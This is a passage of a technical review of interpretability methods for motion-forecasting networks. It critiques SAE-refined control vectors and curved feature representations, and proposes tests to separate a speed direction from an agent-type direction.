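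$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus $3\times10^{-4}$ times the sum of the coefficients, which pushes small coefficients to zero. Taş and Wagner hoped that this would separate the motion features more cleanly. They encode the hidden states of both classes, apply PCA to the differences between the coefficients, and decode the result:

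$$V' = \mathrm{PCA}(S^{+} - S^{-}), \qquad V = W_{\text{dec}}V' + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The SAE is needed only to compute $V$, so it does not slow down the forecasts. Of the SAEs tested, which had 16 to 512 coefficients, the one with 128 was preferred because its speed vector changed predicted speed most nearly in proportion to $\tau$. This SAE has no more coefficients than the hidden state has dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models usually have many times more.

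The distinction between filters and patterns also applies to SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites Haufe and colleagues to argue that the encoder weights only detect a feature, while the decoder weights describe how that feature appears in the hidden state. Taş and Wagner use the decoder to compute $V$, which is consistent with this argument.

SAE vectors did poorly in *AxBench*, scoring 0.695 for detection and 0.165 for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute much of the weak steering to the automatically generated labels. They relabelled SAE features in a Gemma 2 model by matching them with the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several of these sites, the steering scores came close to those of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added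 weights, though prompting remained better. Taş and Wagner avoid the labelling problem because they use motion classes to determine how the SAE features combine, so they never need to name an individual feature.

The last equation contains a questionable term. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ belongs in the reconstruction of a complete hidden state, but $V$ represents a difference between two hidden states, where it should cancel:

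$$(W_{\text{dec}}s^{+} + b_{\text{dec}}) - (W_{\text{dec}}s^{-} + b_{\text{dec}}) = W_{\text{dec}}(s^{+} - s^{-}).$$

Adding the bias gives every control vector a common part that is unrelated to its feature. For example, if the decoded vectors for two unrelated features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), adding a bias of (0, 0, 1) reduces the angle between them from 90 to 60 degrees. The sign of the principal component also matters more, because reversing $V'$ no longer simply reverses $V$.

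Taş and Wagner justify the decoding step with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which points in a high-dimensional space can be projected into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. The lemma does not explain why the bias should be there, and their preferred SAE does not reduce the number of dimensions.

In practice the bias may do little harm. With the preferred SAE, each refined vector is only 12 to 20 degrees from the plain PCA vector for the same feature, and some of that difference must come from the encoding. Comparing $V$ with $W_{\text{dec}}V'$ would show how much comes from the bias, and it needs no further training.

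## Lines, circles and many dimensions

Probe weights, differences of means and principal components each reduce a feature to a single latent direction. Taş and Wagner steer forecasts by moving hidden states either way along such a direction. A single direction suits speed, which runs from low to high, but not heading, which returns to its starting value after a full turn.

### The linear representation hypothesis

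The idea behind single latent directions is the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims about language models: every feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and a hidden state is a sum of a few such features. In symbols,

$$h = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for the input $x$ (usually zero) and $v_i$ is that feature's latent direction. These latent directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so changing one feature barely affects the others.

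Engels and colleagues dispute only the first claim. In their version, $f_i$ can be a short list of numbers, and a matrix replaces $v_i$. Any two one-dimensional features could then count as one two-dimensional feature, so their definition requires a multi-dimensional feature to be irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Heading, stored as a cosine and a sine, meets this condition when all headings are common. When the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0, and rotating the axes does not remove the dependence. Velocity may not meet it, because its eastward and northward components count as two one-dimensional features if they are independent and normally distributed.

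Features can also bend. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines a representation manifold as the curve, loop or surface that a continuous quantity $z$ traces in latent space, and writes it as

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z).$$

A linear probe can read the functions $f_k$ and their weighted sums. On a circle, these functions are the cosine and the sine. On a straight line, the only function is $z$ itself, so every linear score rises or falls steadily with speed. A linear score can peak at moderate speeds only if the curve bends. Modell found a bent curve for the release dates of songs, books and films in the language model Llama 2, where linear readouts could roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

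This suggests a way to test whether a forecasting model represents speed along a straight line or a curve. One would fit a linear probe to the square of the speed, after subtracting the part that speed predicts linearly. An R² near zero would be consistent with a straight line, and a clearly positive R² would show a bend. An untrained copy of the network should serve as the reference, since layers with random weights can also bend a line.

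### Speed and heading from two coordinates

As the discussion of usable information mentioned, a linear probe cannot recover speed from the two components of a car's velocity if all headings are equally common at every speed. With the components written as $(v_x, v_y) = (s\cos\theta, s\sin\theta)$, where $s$ is speed and $\theta$ heading, the covariance between speed and the first coordinate is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s, s\cos\theta) = \mathbb{E}[s^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta] - \mathbb{E}[s]^2\,\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta] = 0,$$

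because the average cosine is zero. The same holds for the second coordinate. Both regression weights are therefore zero, and the best linear predictor is a constant, the mean speed. If half the cars drive at 5 metres per second and half at 15, it predicts 10 for all of them.

One further layer can make speed readable by a linear decoder. For example, suppose that eight units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_x\cos\varphi_k + v_y\sin\varphi_k)$, with the angles $\varphi_k$ spaced 45 degrees apart. The sum of their outputs, multiplied by $\pi/8$, is within about 5 per cent of the speed for every heading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes features that a linear decoder can recover almost perfectly from those that need a nonlinear one. Speed starts in the second group, and this layer moves it most of the way to the first.

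Heading has the opposite problem, because no single coordinate can represent it. Projecting $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ onto any latent direction gives the same value for two different headings. On the cosine axis, for example, 60 and 300 degrees both give 0.5. The best linear probe for the angle itself, measured from −180 to 180 degrees, predicts $2\sin\theta$ in radians. Its R² is 0.61, yet for a heading of 179 degrees it predicts about 2 degrees. Separate linear readouts of the sine and cosine recover the heading exactly.

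### Rings in language models

The best-known circular features are the days of the week and the months. Engels and colleagues found both in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar latent directions from sparse autoencoders. They then tested whether models use the circles by giving Mistral and Llama 3 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and editing the hidden state for "Monday". They moved it to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

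If a model represents a feature along a curve, adding a fixed vector can move a hidden state to a point that no ordinary input produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two paths for moving Llama 3.1's hidden state from one weekday to another. Along a curve fitted through the days, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in between. Along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the ring of days, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

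However, a ring of sampled points may not be a continuous feature. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at an early layer and found that the output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. They also tested whether positions between two days stand for times of day. Moving halfway to the next or previous day shifted the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while steps of the same size away from the ring shifted it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Unlike weekdays, heading is continuous, so the result may not apply to it, but a ring fitted through a handful of headings would still need the same test.

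### Rolling balls in video encoders

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido et al., 2026) looked for speed and heading in three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2. Both are video encoders trained to fill in missing parts of clips. V-JEPA 2 predicts vectors that represent the missing parts, while VideoMAE-v2 predicts their pixels. Neither receives speed or heading as an input.

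The 392 main test clips each show a single simulated ball rolling in a straight line for two thirds of a second, seen from above. They cover eight headings, seven speeds from 1 to 7 m/s and seven starting positions. Another 280 clips show balls that start at rest and accelerate at a constant rate between 2 and 10 m/s². At every layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all patches (small blocks of the video) and fitted linear probes.

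Probes could read speed and the magnitude of acceleration from the earliest layers. They could read heading reliably only from about a third of the way through the network, in a band of layers that Joseph and colleagues call the Physics Emergence Zone. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes, and their accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent.

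This order reverses the example with two velocity coordinates, where heading is readable and speed is not. One likely reason is that each patch spans two frames. The amount of change between the frames depends on the ball's speed, and averaging over patches preserves it. Heading requires comparing positions. The early layers hold signals about heading, but these are tied to particular places in the picture. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, individual patches began to give reliable headings between layers 7 and 8. Around the same depth, probes trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

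The acceleration result is weaker than it looks. Joseph and colleagues take it as evidence that the encoders do not derive acceleration from velocity. But all the accelerating balls start at rest and roll for the same time, so their average speed is exactly proportional to their acceleration. A probe for acceleration could therefore be detecting speed instead. Clips with varied starting speeds would separate the two.

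To find out how heading becomes readable, the team blocked attention between nearby patches in the emergence zone of V-JEPA 2:

| Blocked attention | Heading (R²) | Possible or impossible | Still-image recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 3 patches away | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Up to 1 time step away | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
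| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Blocking attention to nearby patches in either space or time barely affects how well heading can be read, but blocking both makes it almost unreadable. The encoder therefore seems able to use one kind of local attention to compensate for losing the other. In the last row, accuracy at telling possible clips from impossible ones falls almost to chance while heading is still quite readable, so that judgement must depend on more than heading. The two sets of probes also use subspaces that overlap no more than random ones would.

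### How many dimensions does heading occupy?

At the end of the emergence zone, many units respond most strongly to one particular heading. Joseph and colleagues described each unit's response as $\beta_0 + \beta_c\cos\theta + \beta_s\sin\theta$ and took the angle of $(\beta_c, \beta_s)$ as its preferred heading. At layer 8 the preferred headings form an orderly ring that covers the full circle, while at layer 0 they do not. They found no such ring for speed. The formula assigns a preferred heading even to a unit that responds at random, so the evidence for the ring is how well the formula fits and how evenly the preferred headings cover the circle. The clips contain only eight headings, which is too few to show whether the ring is continuous. Clips at 20 or 70 degrees would help decide this.

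The team then counted how many dimensions speed and heading took up. For heading, they trained a linear probe to predict its sine and cosine, removed the two directions given by the probe's weights from the hidden states, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes did little better than guessing. By this count, speed took up 16 to 31 of the 1,024 dimensions in the 24-layer model. Heading took up 62 to 136 in the middle layers and 400 in the last four layers.

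Steering needed many dimensions as well. At layer 8, the team tried to change the represented heading of every test clip to 90 degrees, then measured the result with a separate probe fitted to the test clips. Before steering, this probe's readings were on average 82.9 degrees from the target. Changing the hidden states along the weights of up to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, and using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

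Joseph and colleagues conclude that heading is a high-dimensional feature, but their experiments may overstate the number of dimensions because they remove filters (probe weights) rather than patterns. In the previous section's two-coordinate example, the filter is (1, −0.9) and the pattern is (1, 0). A second probe still classifies 60 per cent of the cars correctly after the filter is removed, so the procedure would find a second dimension for a feature whose average shifts along only one.

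Removing patterns would give a much smaller count. A linear regression has the weights $\Sigma_h^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)$, which are zero once the hidden states no longer covary with the target. For heading, once the two latent directions $\mathrm{Cov}(h,\cos\theta)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(h,\sin\theta)$ are removed, no linear regression on the same data can do better than a constant. The large counts therefore show that many separate readouts of heading are possible, which is a kind of redundancy, but not that the ring itself extends through a hundred dimensions.

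A similar objection applies to the steering result. Suppose a linear probe gives the correct heading, on average, for clips at 0 degrees and for clips at 90 degrees. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for those headings must then move the probe's average output from one to the other, so a single vector is enough. Heading differs from speed in that a clip at 180 degrees needs a different vector to reach the same target. Joseph and colleagues found that changing the ring alone had little effect, so steering with differences of means would be a useful comparison. They also measured the effect with a probe, which leaves open whether the encoder's later layers use the altered heading.

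### When the readout changes the verdict

All these results depend on linear probes. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of readout on the same video encoders. The task was to judge whether a clip is physically plausible, so their results do not directly concern speed or heading.

The linear probe and the MLP probe (a small network with one or more hidden layers) received the hidden states averaged over all patches and times. The attentive probe received the separate hidden states and could compare them. One of the two benchmarks consists of pairs of nearly identical clips, one plausible and one not. Pair consistency is the share of pairs in which the probe classifies both clips correctly. Guessing at random, independently for each clip, would give 25 per cent.

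| Encoder | Linear | MLP | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2% | 71.9% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |

Which model appears to represent plausibility best depends on the probe. The video generator LTX-Video ranks first with linear probes but last with attentive ones. V-JEPA appears to hardly represent plausibility when tested with linear probes, yet it is almost always right with attentive probes. Linear and MLP probes receive the same averages, so comparing them isolates the effect of nonlinearity. The attentive probe can also use the order and position of events, so its further gain may not come from curvature. On the second benchmark, which had only 51 test scenes, the differences between probes were smaller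 and less consistent.

With stronger probes, it is again unclear whether the encoder or the probe computes the answer. Shuffling the frames lowered the attentive probes' pair consistency by 14 to 49 percentage points, so these probes do depend on motion. Punzo and colleagues also trained them on random labels, and V-JEPA's score fell from 95 to 10 per cent, which makes a flaw in the evaluation unlikely. But even a powerful probe cannot predict random labels for new clips, so this control cannot show that the encoder had already computed the answer. Fitting the same attentive probe to an untrained encoder would be more informative.

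Comparing linear and MLP probes on the same RedMotion hidden states could help explain why the linear acceleration probes were weak. If the MLP probe did much better, acceleration would be present in a nonlinear form. If both did equally badly, noisy labels or missing information would be more likely explanations.

### A right push that stopped a car

Taş and Wagner give one example in which curvature may have affected a forecast. They applied their control vector for turning, which runs from left to right, to a left-turning car from Argoverse 2. Subtracting the vector, a push to the left, made the car move faster in the forecast, while adding it strongly, a push to the right, made the car stationary.

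They suggest that the right push cancels the car's earlier left turn, leaving "a virtually stationary past". Angles alone don't fully explain this, because a left turn and an equal right turn add up to driving straight on, not to standing still.

The result makes more sense if the hidden states represent turning along a curve. Suppose they hold the car's velocity at the end of the turn, in a frame aligned with its heading at the start. Driving straight on at speed $s$ is then $(s, 0)$, a 90-degree left turn is $(0, s)$ and a 90-degree right turn is $(0, -s)$. The straight line between the two turns passes through $(0, 0)$, where the car is stationary, instead of $(s, 0)$. For 45-degree turns, the midpoint is $(0.71s, 0)$, where the car is slower but still moving. A push to the left from $(0, s)$ increases the speed, as it did in the example. On this account, the sideways motion cancels, as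 Taş and Wagner propose, and the car stops because the vector moves the hidden state in a straight line while the feature is curved.

A third possibility does not require curvature. The angle between the plain left–right vector and the speed vector is 122.6 degrees, so each unit of push to the right also moves the hidden state 0.54 units towards lower speed, and a push to the left moves it towards higher speed. This could come from the data, since where people drive on the right, right turns are tighter and often slower than left turns. Taş and Wagner do not say which dataset these angles come from, so the angles may not apply to the model in the example.

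Testing a car that is turning right would help to decide between these explanations. A push to the left should slow this car down if the left–right vector cancels sideways motion or cuts across a curve, but speed it up if the vector contains some speed. One could also remove the component along the speed vector from the left–right vector and repeat the original example. If the left-turning car still stopped, the third explanation would be wrong.

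## When a direction for agent type is really a direction for speed

The turning vector that stopped a left-turning car may have partly encoded speed, but the overlap with speed is far greater for agent type. Taş and Wagner fitted one control vector from pedestrian to vehicle and another from low to high speed, and the two are almost parallel. Adding the agent-type vector to test how a forecast depends on agent type therefore changes the hidden states in nearly the same way as adding the speed vector.

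### The angles between the control vectors

Taş and Wagner measured the angle between every pair of their plain PCA vectors, and again after refining the vectors with their preferred SAE. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the plain vectors.

| Pair of vectors | Plain PCA | With SAE | Cosine (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 11.5° | 9.5° | 0.98 |
| Speed and agent type | 10.9° | 7.8° | 0.98 |
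| Acceleration and agent type | 6.8° | 7.0° | 0.99 |
| Speed and turning | 122.6° | 120.6° | −0.54 |
| Acceleration and turning | 126.8° | 122.9° | −0.60 |
| Agent type and turning | 128.7° | 125.8° | −0.63 |

Two random vectors in 128 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$, so about two thirds of random pairs are between 85 and 95 degrees apart. A cosine of 0.98 is 11 standard deviations from zero.

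Taş and Wagner expected the small angles. They argue that adding the speed or acceleration vector makes a road user move faster, and that a change from pedestrian to vehicle also goes with faster motion. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the agent-type vector represents agent type at all. It also doesn't explain why the agent-type vector is closest to acceleration. If vehicles are simply faster, it should be closest to speed.

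The SAE did not help separate these features. The refined vectors for speed and agent type are 3 degrees closer together than the plain ones, and the angle between them stays between 7.6 and 9.3 degrees for all six SAE sizes that Taş and Wagner tried. Each refined vector for speed, acceleration or agent type is between 17 and 26 degrees from all three plain vectors, and one of them is closer to another feature's plain vector than to its own. The decoder bias in every refined vector could be pulling them together, but it can't explain the small angles between the plain vectors, which don't contain it.

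### How well speed predicts agent type

The confound is strong enough that speed alone nearly separates pedestrians from vehicles. Taş and Wagner put the standard deviation of speed at about 5 metres per second for vehicles, around a mean of 12, and at 0.7 for pedestrians, around a mean of 1.5. Suppose that both distributions are normal, and that a rule calls everything above 4 metres per second a vehicle. It then classifies correctly

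$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{12-4}{5}\right) = \Phi(1.6) \approx 94.5\% \text{ of vehicles}$$

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4-1.5}{0.7}\right) \approx \Phi(3.6) \approx 99.98\% \text{ of pedestrians},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

The rule would work less well in real traffic, because many vehicles are parked or waiting. Taş and Wagner's turning labels put 28 per cent of the Waymo examples in the stationary class. If that share of vehicles stood still and the rest followed the normal distribution, the rule would correctly identify only 68 per cent of vehicles. Speed is also a poor way to tell cyclists from vehicles. Cyclists' speeds have a mean of about 7 metres per second and a standard deviation of 3, and even the best single threshold would be right only about 75 per cent of the time if cyclists and vehicles were equally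 common.

RedMotion's agent-type probe scored at least 99.8 per cent on Waymo, so it can't have relied on speed alone. The hidden states must also contain other information about agent type, which the probe can use even though the agent-type control vector points in almost the same direction as the speed vector.

Taş and Wagner describe their features as "not highly correlated" and refer to heatmaps captioned as Spearman correlations, which compare how two quantities rank the same items. But according to the same captions, the values shown are distances between the average hidden states of the classes, divided by the largest such distance. These distances don't show how often the labels occur together. The relevant figure is the correlation between agent type and speed across individual road users. Under the normal distributions above, it would be 0.83 with equal numbers of pedestrians and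 vehicles, and still 0.55 with one pedestrian for every nine vehicles.

### Confounded data, PCA or a shared axis

The small angle could come from the data alone, even if the network keeps speed and agent type strictly apart. Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is speed in metres per second, and the second is 0 for pedestrians and 2 for vehicles. Speed and agent type are then at right angles. But vehicles are on average 10.5 metres per second faster, so the average difference between the two types is (10.5, 2), which is only 10.8 degrees from the speed axis. (The 2 was picked to come close to the measured angle.)

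*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in image networks. Beards and neckties often occur together in photographs of celebrities, and the latent directions for such pairs are similar. Adding the necktie direction to the latent code of a face generator also produced moustaches and glasses. The directions were patterns, not principal components, so the effect doesn't require PCA.

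Refitting the vectors with a penalty on any departure from right angles gave a necktie vector that added a necktie with much less of the other concepts, and the vectors still separated the images almost as well as before. The overlap is therefore not needed to tell the concepts apart, but this result doesn't show how the network arranges them, since the penalty would produce right angles in any case. The same repair would also be sensitive to estimation error for agent type, because subtracting the speed component from the plain agent-type vector leaves only 19 per cent of its length. Any error in the original vector becomes about five times as large relative to what remains.

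PCA can make the problem worse because it favours the latent direction in which road users vary most. In the two-coordinate example, the first principal component of random vehicle–pedestrian differences, computed without centring, is 8.8 degrees from the speed axis, slightly closer than the difference of means. With centring, it lies exactly on the speed axis, so its agent-type coordinate is zero.

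The effect could be much larger for acceleration. Suppose the second coordinate is 0 for decelerating road users and 2 for accelerating ones, the accelerating ones are on average 1 metre per second faster, and speed has a standard deviation of 5 metres per second in both groups. The difference of means is then 63 degrees from the speed axis, but the uncentred component is only 2.4 degrees from it. PCA might also explain why acceleration is closest to agent type. Both acceleration classes contain pedestrians and vehicles, so some of the largest differences come from randomly pairing a slow pedestrian with a fast vehicle. A component that follows those differences would resemble the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector.

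PCA did not return the same axis for every feature, though. The axes for turning and speed are 57 degrees apart.

The remaining possibility is that the network uses a shared axis for speed and agent type. Agent type matters to a forecast largely because it indicates how fast the road user is likely to go, so a network could represent "vehicle" partly as a shift towards higher speed. The probe's accuracy of 99.8 per cent conflicts with the idea that agent type is only a position on the speed axis. But if agent type shifts the hidden state mostly along the speed axis and slightly along others, that fits both the accuracy and the angles.

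The confound also affects the speed vector. Under the normal distributions, hardly any pedestrian or cyclist exceeds 50 km/h, so the high class consists almost entirely of vehicles, while the low class contains every pedestrian and about half of the cyclists. The vector from low to high speed therefore partly reflects agent type. The vector from moderate to high speed, which leaves out pedestrians, steered worst. Its strength had a correlation of only 0.36 with the change in predicted speed, compared with 0.99 for the low-to-high vector. The low-to-high vector may steer better partly because it captures the difference between pedestrians and vehicles, but the means of the moderate and high classes are close together, which could also explain the gap.

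### Tests that separate speed from agent type

The easiest test is to replace PCA with the difference of means on the same road users. If the angle between the agent-type vector and the speed vector grows a lot, PCA caused the small angle. A second test is to divide the road users into two groups at random and apply PCA to the differences between the groups. If the resulting vectors are also within about 10 degrees of the speed vector, the small angle is little evidence about agent type.

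Pairing agents of different types that move at the same speed addresses the confound in the data itself. Pedestrians and vehicles overlap too little in speed for this to work well. Under the normal distributions, less than 1 per cent of vehicles move at 1 to 2 metres per second, and most of those are pulling away or stopping, so they would differ from pedestrians in acceleration. Slow cars and fast cyclists work better because about half of all cyclists and a fifth of vehicles travel at 5 to 9 metres per second. Each cyclist should be paired with a car that had nearly the same speed at every past time step, which also equalises acceleration. In the two-coordinate example, the difference within every matched pair is then (0, 2), which is at right angles to the speed direction.

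The table shows the angle to expect between the agent-type vector and a speed vector if only one of the explanations is true. The speed vector should be computed from vehicles only, so that differences between agent types don't affect it.

| Agent-type vector | Confounded data | PCA | Shared axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, all road users | small | large | small |
| Average over speed-matched pairs | large | large | small |
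| Agent type swapped, path unchanged | large | large | small |

A probe for agent type with speed regressed out answers a different question, namely whether the hidden states contain agent type beyond what speed reveals. Before fitting the probe, one subtracts the part of each hidden state that speed predicts:

$$\tilde h = h - a_w\,(s - \bar s),$$

where $s$ is the road user's speed, $\bar s$ the mean speed, and $a_w$ the average change in the hidden state per unit of speed within a single agent type. The words "within a single agent type" matter here. A slope estimated across all road users would itself contain agent type. In the two-coordinate example with equally many pedestrians and vehicles, subtracting it would remove about two thirds of the difference between the types, and the probe would look worse than it should. If the network represents speed along a curve, the subtraction can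 also leave some speed behind. A new speed probe on $\tilde h$ would reveal that.

Another useful test is to train a speed probe on cars and test it on pedestrians. If its estimates rise one-for-one with true speed, the network represents the speed of both types along the same latent direction. If there is a constant error as well, such as estimates that are 2 metres per second too low for every pedestrian, that would suggest that agent type shifts hidden states along that direction. If the estimates don't follow pedestrian speed at all, the network represents it elsewhere. Unless the training data includes many slow cars, the probe has to extrapolate to pedestrian speeds, and a failure would be ambiguous.

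Taş and Wagner report none of these tests for their vectors. All of the tests could use the existing models, and most need only hidden states that the models have already produced.

### Swapping the agent type

The cleanest test is to change the agent type in the input and keep the path the same. This is possible because forecasting models usually receive the type as a known input, as *DONUT* (2025) states in its task definition. Subtracting the hidden state before the change from the hidden state after it gives the shift due to agent type alone, without matching or regression.

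Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) made such a swap in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*. Their model, HAICU, receives a probability for each agent type instead of a single label. In a test scene with a pedestrian, a stopped car that was starting to move and two vehicles driving straight ahead, they set every road user's type to "pedestrian" with full certainty and kept the recorded motion. HAICU then predicted normal walking speeds for all of them, and its forecast for the actual pedestrian hardly changed. When they instead spread the probability evenly over all types, the forecasts became more uncertain.

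The swap slowed the cars' predicted motion although their measured speeds had not changed. A genuine representation of agent type can therefore affect forecast speed, so a forecast that gets faster when someone adds the agent-type vector is not evidence that the vector really represents speed. Probing the network's record of past motion for current speed should distinguish the two. Swapping the type should not change the probe's reading, but moving the hidden state along a speed axis should. Ivanovic and colleagues show one scene and no hidden states, so their result can't be used to tell whether agent type and speed share an axis in HAICU.

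Artificially swapping an agent's type label can also create an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a pedestrian moving at 12 metres per second. HPTR also receives each agent's size, so its input would describe a pedestrian as long as a car. In Trajectron++, an earlier forecasting model, predictions of a car's future became much more uncertain when the car was labelled "pedestrian". Swaps between cyclist and vehicle at 5 to 9 metres per second would be less likely to cause this problem.

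Recorded misclassifications offer a more natural version of this test. In a dataset from the company Lyft, Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most likely type changed during the recording for 2.1 per cent of road users. About 14,500 switched from one known type to another. These errors often last, since a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3 per cent of them. The road user's path barely changes around each switch, so one could compare the model's hidden states just before and after it.

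### Other counterfactual inputs

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to images in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They used the driving simulator CARLA to render street scenes that were identical except for one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present or whether a pedestrian walked left or right. They produced 500 images of each version at each of up to six distances, then trained linear probes on six small vision-language models to tell the versions apart.

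In ordinary photographs, a probe for pedestrians could score well by detecting pavements or crossings. Here both versions have the same background, so a probe cannot use it to distinguish them. The probes detected nearby pedestrians almost perfectly, but when Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the image, the probes could not reliably identify a pedestrian's walking direction at any distance or layer. Low scores in a matched design are also informative, because no correlated cue could have raised them.

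Theodoridis and colleagues also checked whether the probes had learned the property or only the details of their image sets:

- They compared the weights of probes for the same property in different objects. Probes for the presence of a pedestrian and of a traffic barrel were generally more alike than probes for unrelated properties. For the way a pedestrian or a bicycle was moving, the cosine was at most 0.20, which fits the poor accuracy of those probes.
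- They added the probe weights to the hidden states while the models described an image. This could remove a person from the description or turn one traffic barrel into two, but it did not work for left and right movement.
- They tested the probes on real photographs from the nuScenes driving dataset. Accuracy was 82 to 98 per cent for the presence of pedestrians and 62 to 90 per cent for their number, the latter on only 52 images.

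They worked with single images and did not test speed. For camera-based models, a matched test of speed against agent type would need rendered clips in which a car and a cyclist follow the same path at the same speed. Editing one property of a camera image can easily alter others. This kind of edit is much easier in a forecasting model, because the input is a table of tracks and a researcher can change one column without touching the rest.

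Several forecasting studies have used the table format to delete agents. *CausalAgents* (2022) uses human labels of which agents matter to test how models respond to changes in Waymo scenes. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) estimates how much each surrounding agent contributes to accuracy and finds that removing a single misleading one can improve a forecast markedly. Neither paper examines agent type, but the same edits could test a speed probe. HPTR's early layers mix information from several agents, so a probe's estimate of one car's speed could depend partly on its neighbours. Deleting a neighbour doesn't alter the car's own past, so the estimate should stay the same. If it changes, the probe is partly using information about the surrounding traffic. In camera-based models, a probe for another car's speed can similarly rely on the ego vehicle's speed.

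### Leakage between scenes

Matching leaves fewer examples, and they may come from only a few road users. A single cyclist riding at 6 metres per second can supply dozens of overlapping tracks, and two Waymo tracks that start a tenth of a second apart share 10 of their 11 positions. Splitting the data by scene is therefore especially important after matching.

Similar examples also make a dataset look larger than it is. If $n$ examples come in groups of $m$ per scene, and examples from the same scene have a correlation of $\rho$, an average over them is about as precise as one over

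$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. *Speed in the Blind Spot* trains its probes on 6,000 examples from 547 scenes, about 11 per scene, and tests them on 150 other scenes. With a correlation of 0.9, those 6,000 examples would be worth about 600 independent ones. Using all 20,275 eligible examples from the 560 available training scenes would raise this only to about 620, so new scenes help far more than additional frames from old ones.

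Theodoridis and colleagues separated their data by place. For most properties, they trained probes on eight simulated towns, chose the learning rate on a ninth and tested on a tenth, where a probe that had memorised particular streets would fail.

A variant of the random-label control tests whether a probe can memorise driving logs. Researchers give each log a random label, "fast" or "slow", and split its frames between training and test data. The labels are unrelated to motion, so a test accuracy clearly above 50 per cent means that the probe has memorised the logs.

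The forecasting model's own training data can also leak into the test scenes. *Speed in the Blind Spot* warns that one of its models, Alpamayo-1.5, was trained on data derived from nuScenes, which could affect its results. Test scenes should therefore be new to both the model and the probe. Taş and Wagner scored their probes on the datasets' validation data, so leakage probably doesn't explain the high accuracy on agent type. It wouldn't explain the small angles either, because recognising individual road users would not turn the agent-type vector towards speed.

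## Does the model use the direction?

A probe can pass every test so far, on new scenes and with agent type held fixed, and still read a quantity that the model ignores. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task, and then used a probe to predict the tense of new sentences from the hidden states. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent when the network had been trained on an equally large mixture of tenses. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

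Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the vectors started out random instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, again whether or not tense was useful. In a simpler experiment with strings of letters, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The letter had nothing to do with the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

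HPTR gets speed from its input, much as these networks got tense from their word vectors. The equivalent experiment would be to train HPTR on vehicles alone and then probe it for agent type on all road users.

### Adding, erasing and swapping

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the hidden state $h$ and observe the forecast. They can add a latent direction $v$ with strength $\tau$, giving $h' = h + \tau v$. If the forecast changes, the later layers respond to $v$ at that strength. But researchers choose $\tau$ freely, so these layers may never respond to $v$ in normal operation.

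Swapping takes the amount from a real example. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the value from a fast car A replaces the value in a slow car B:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

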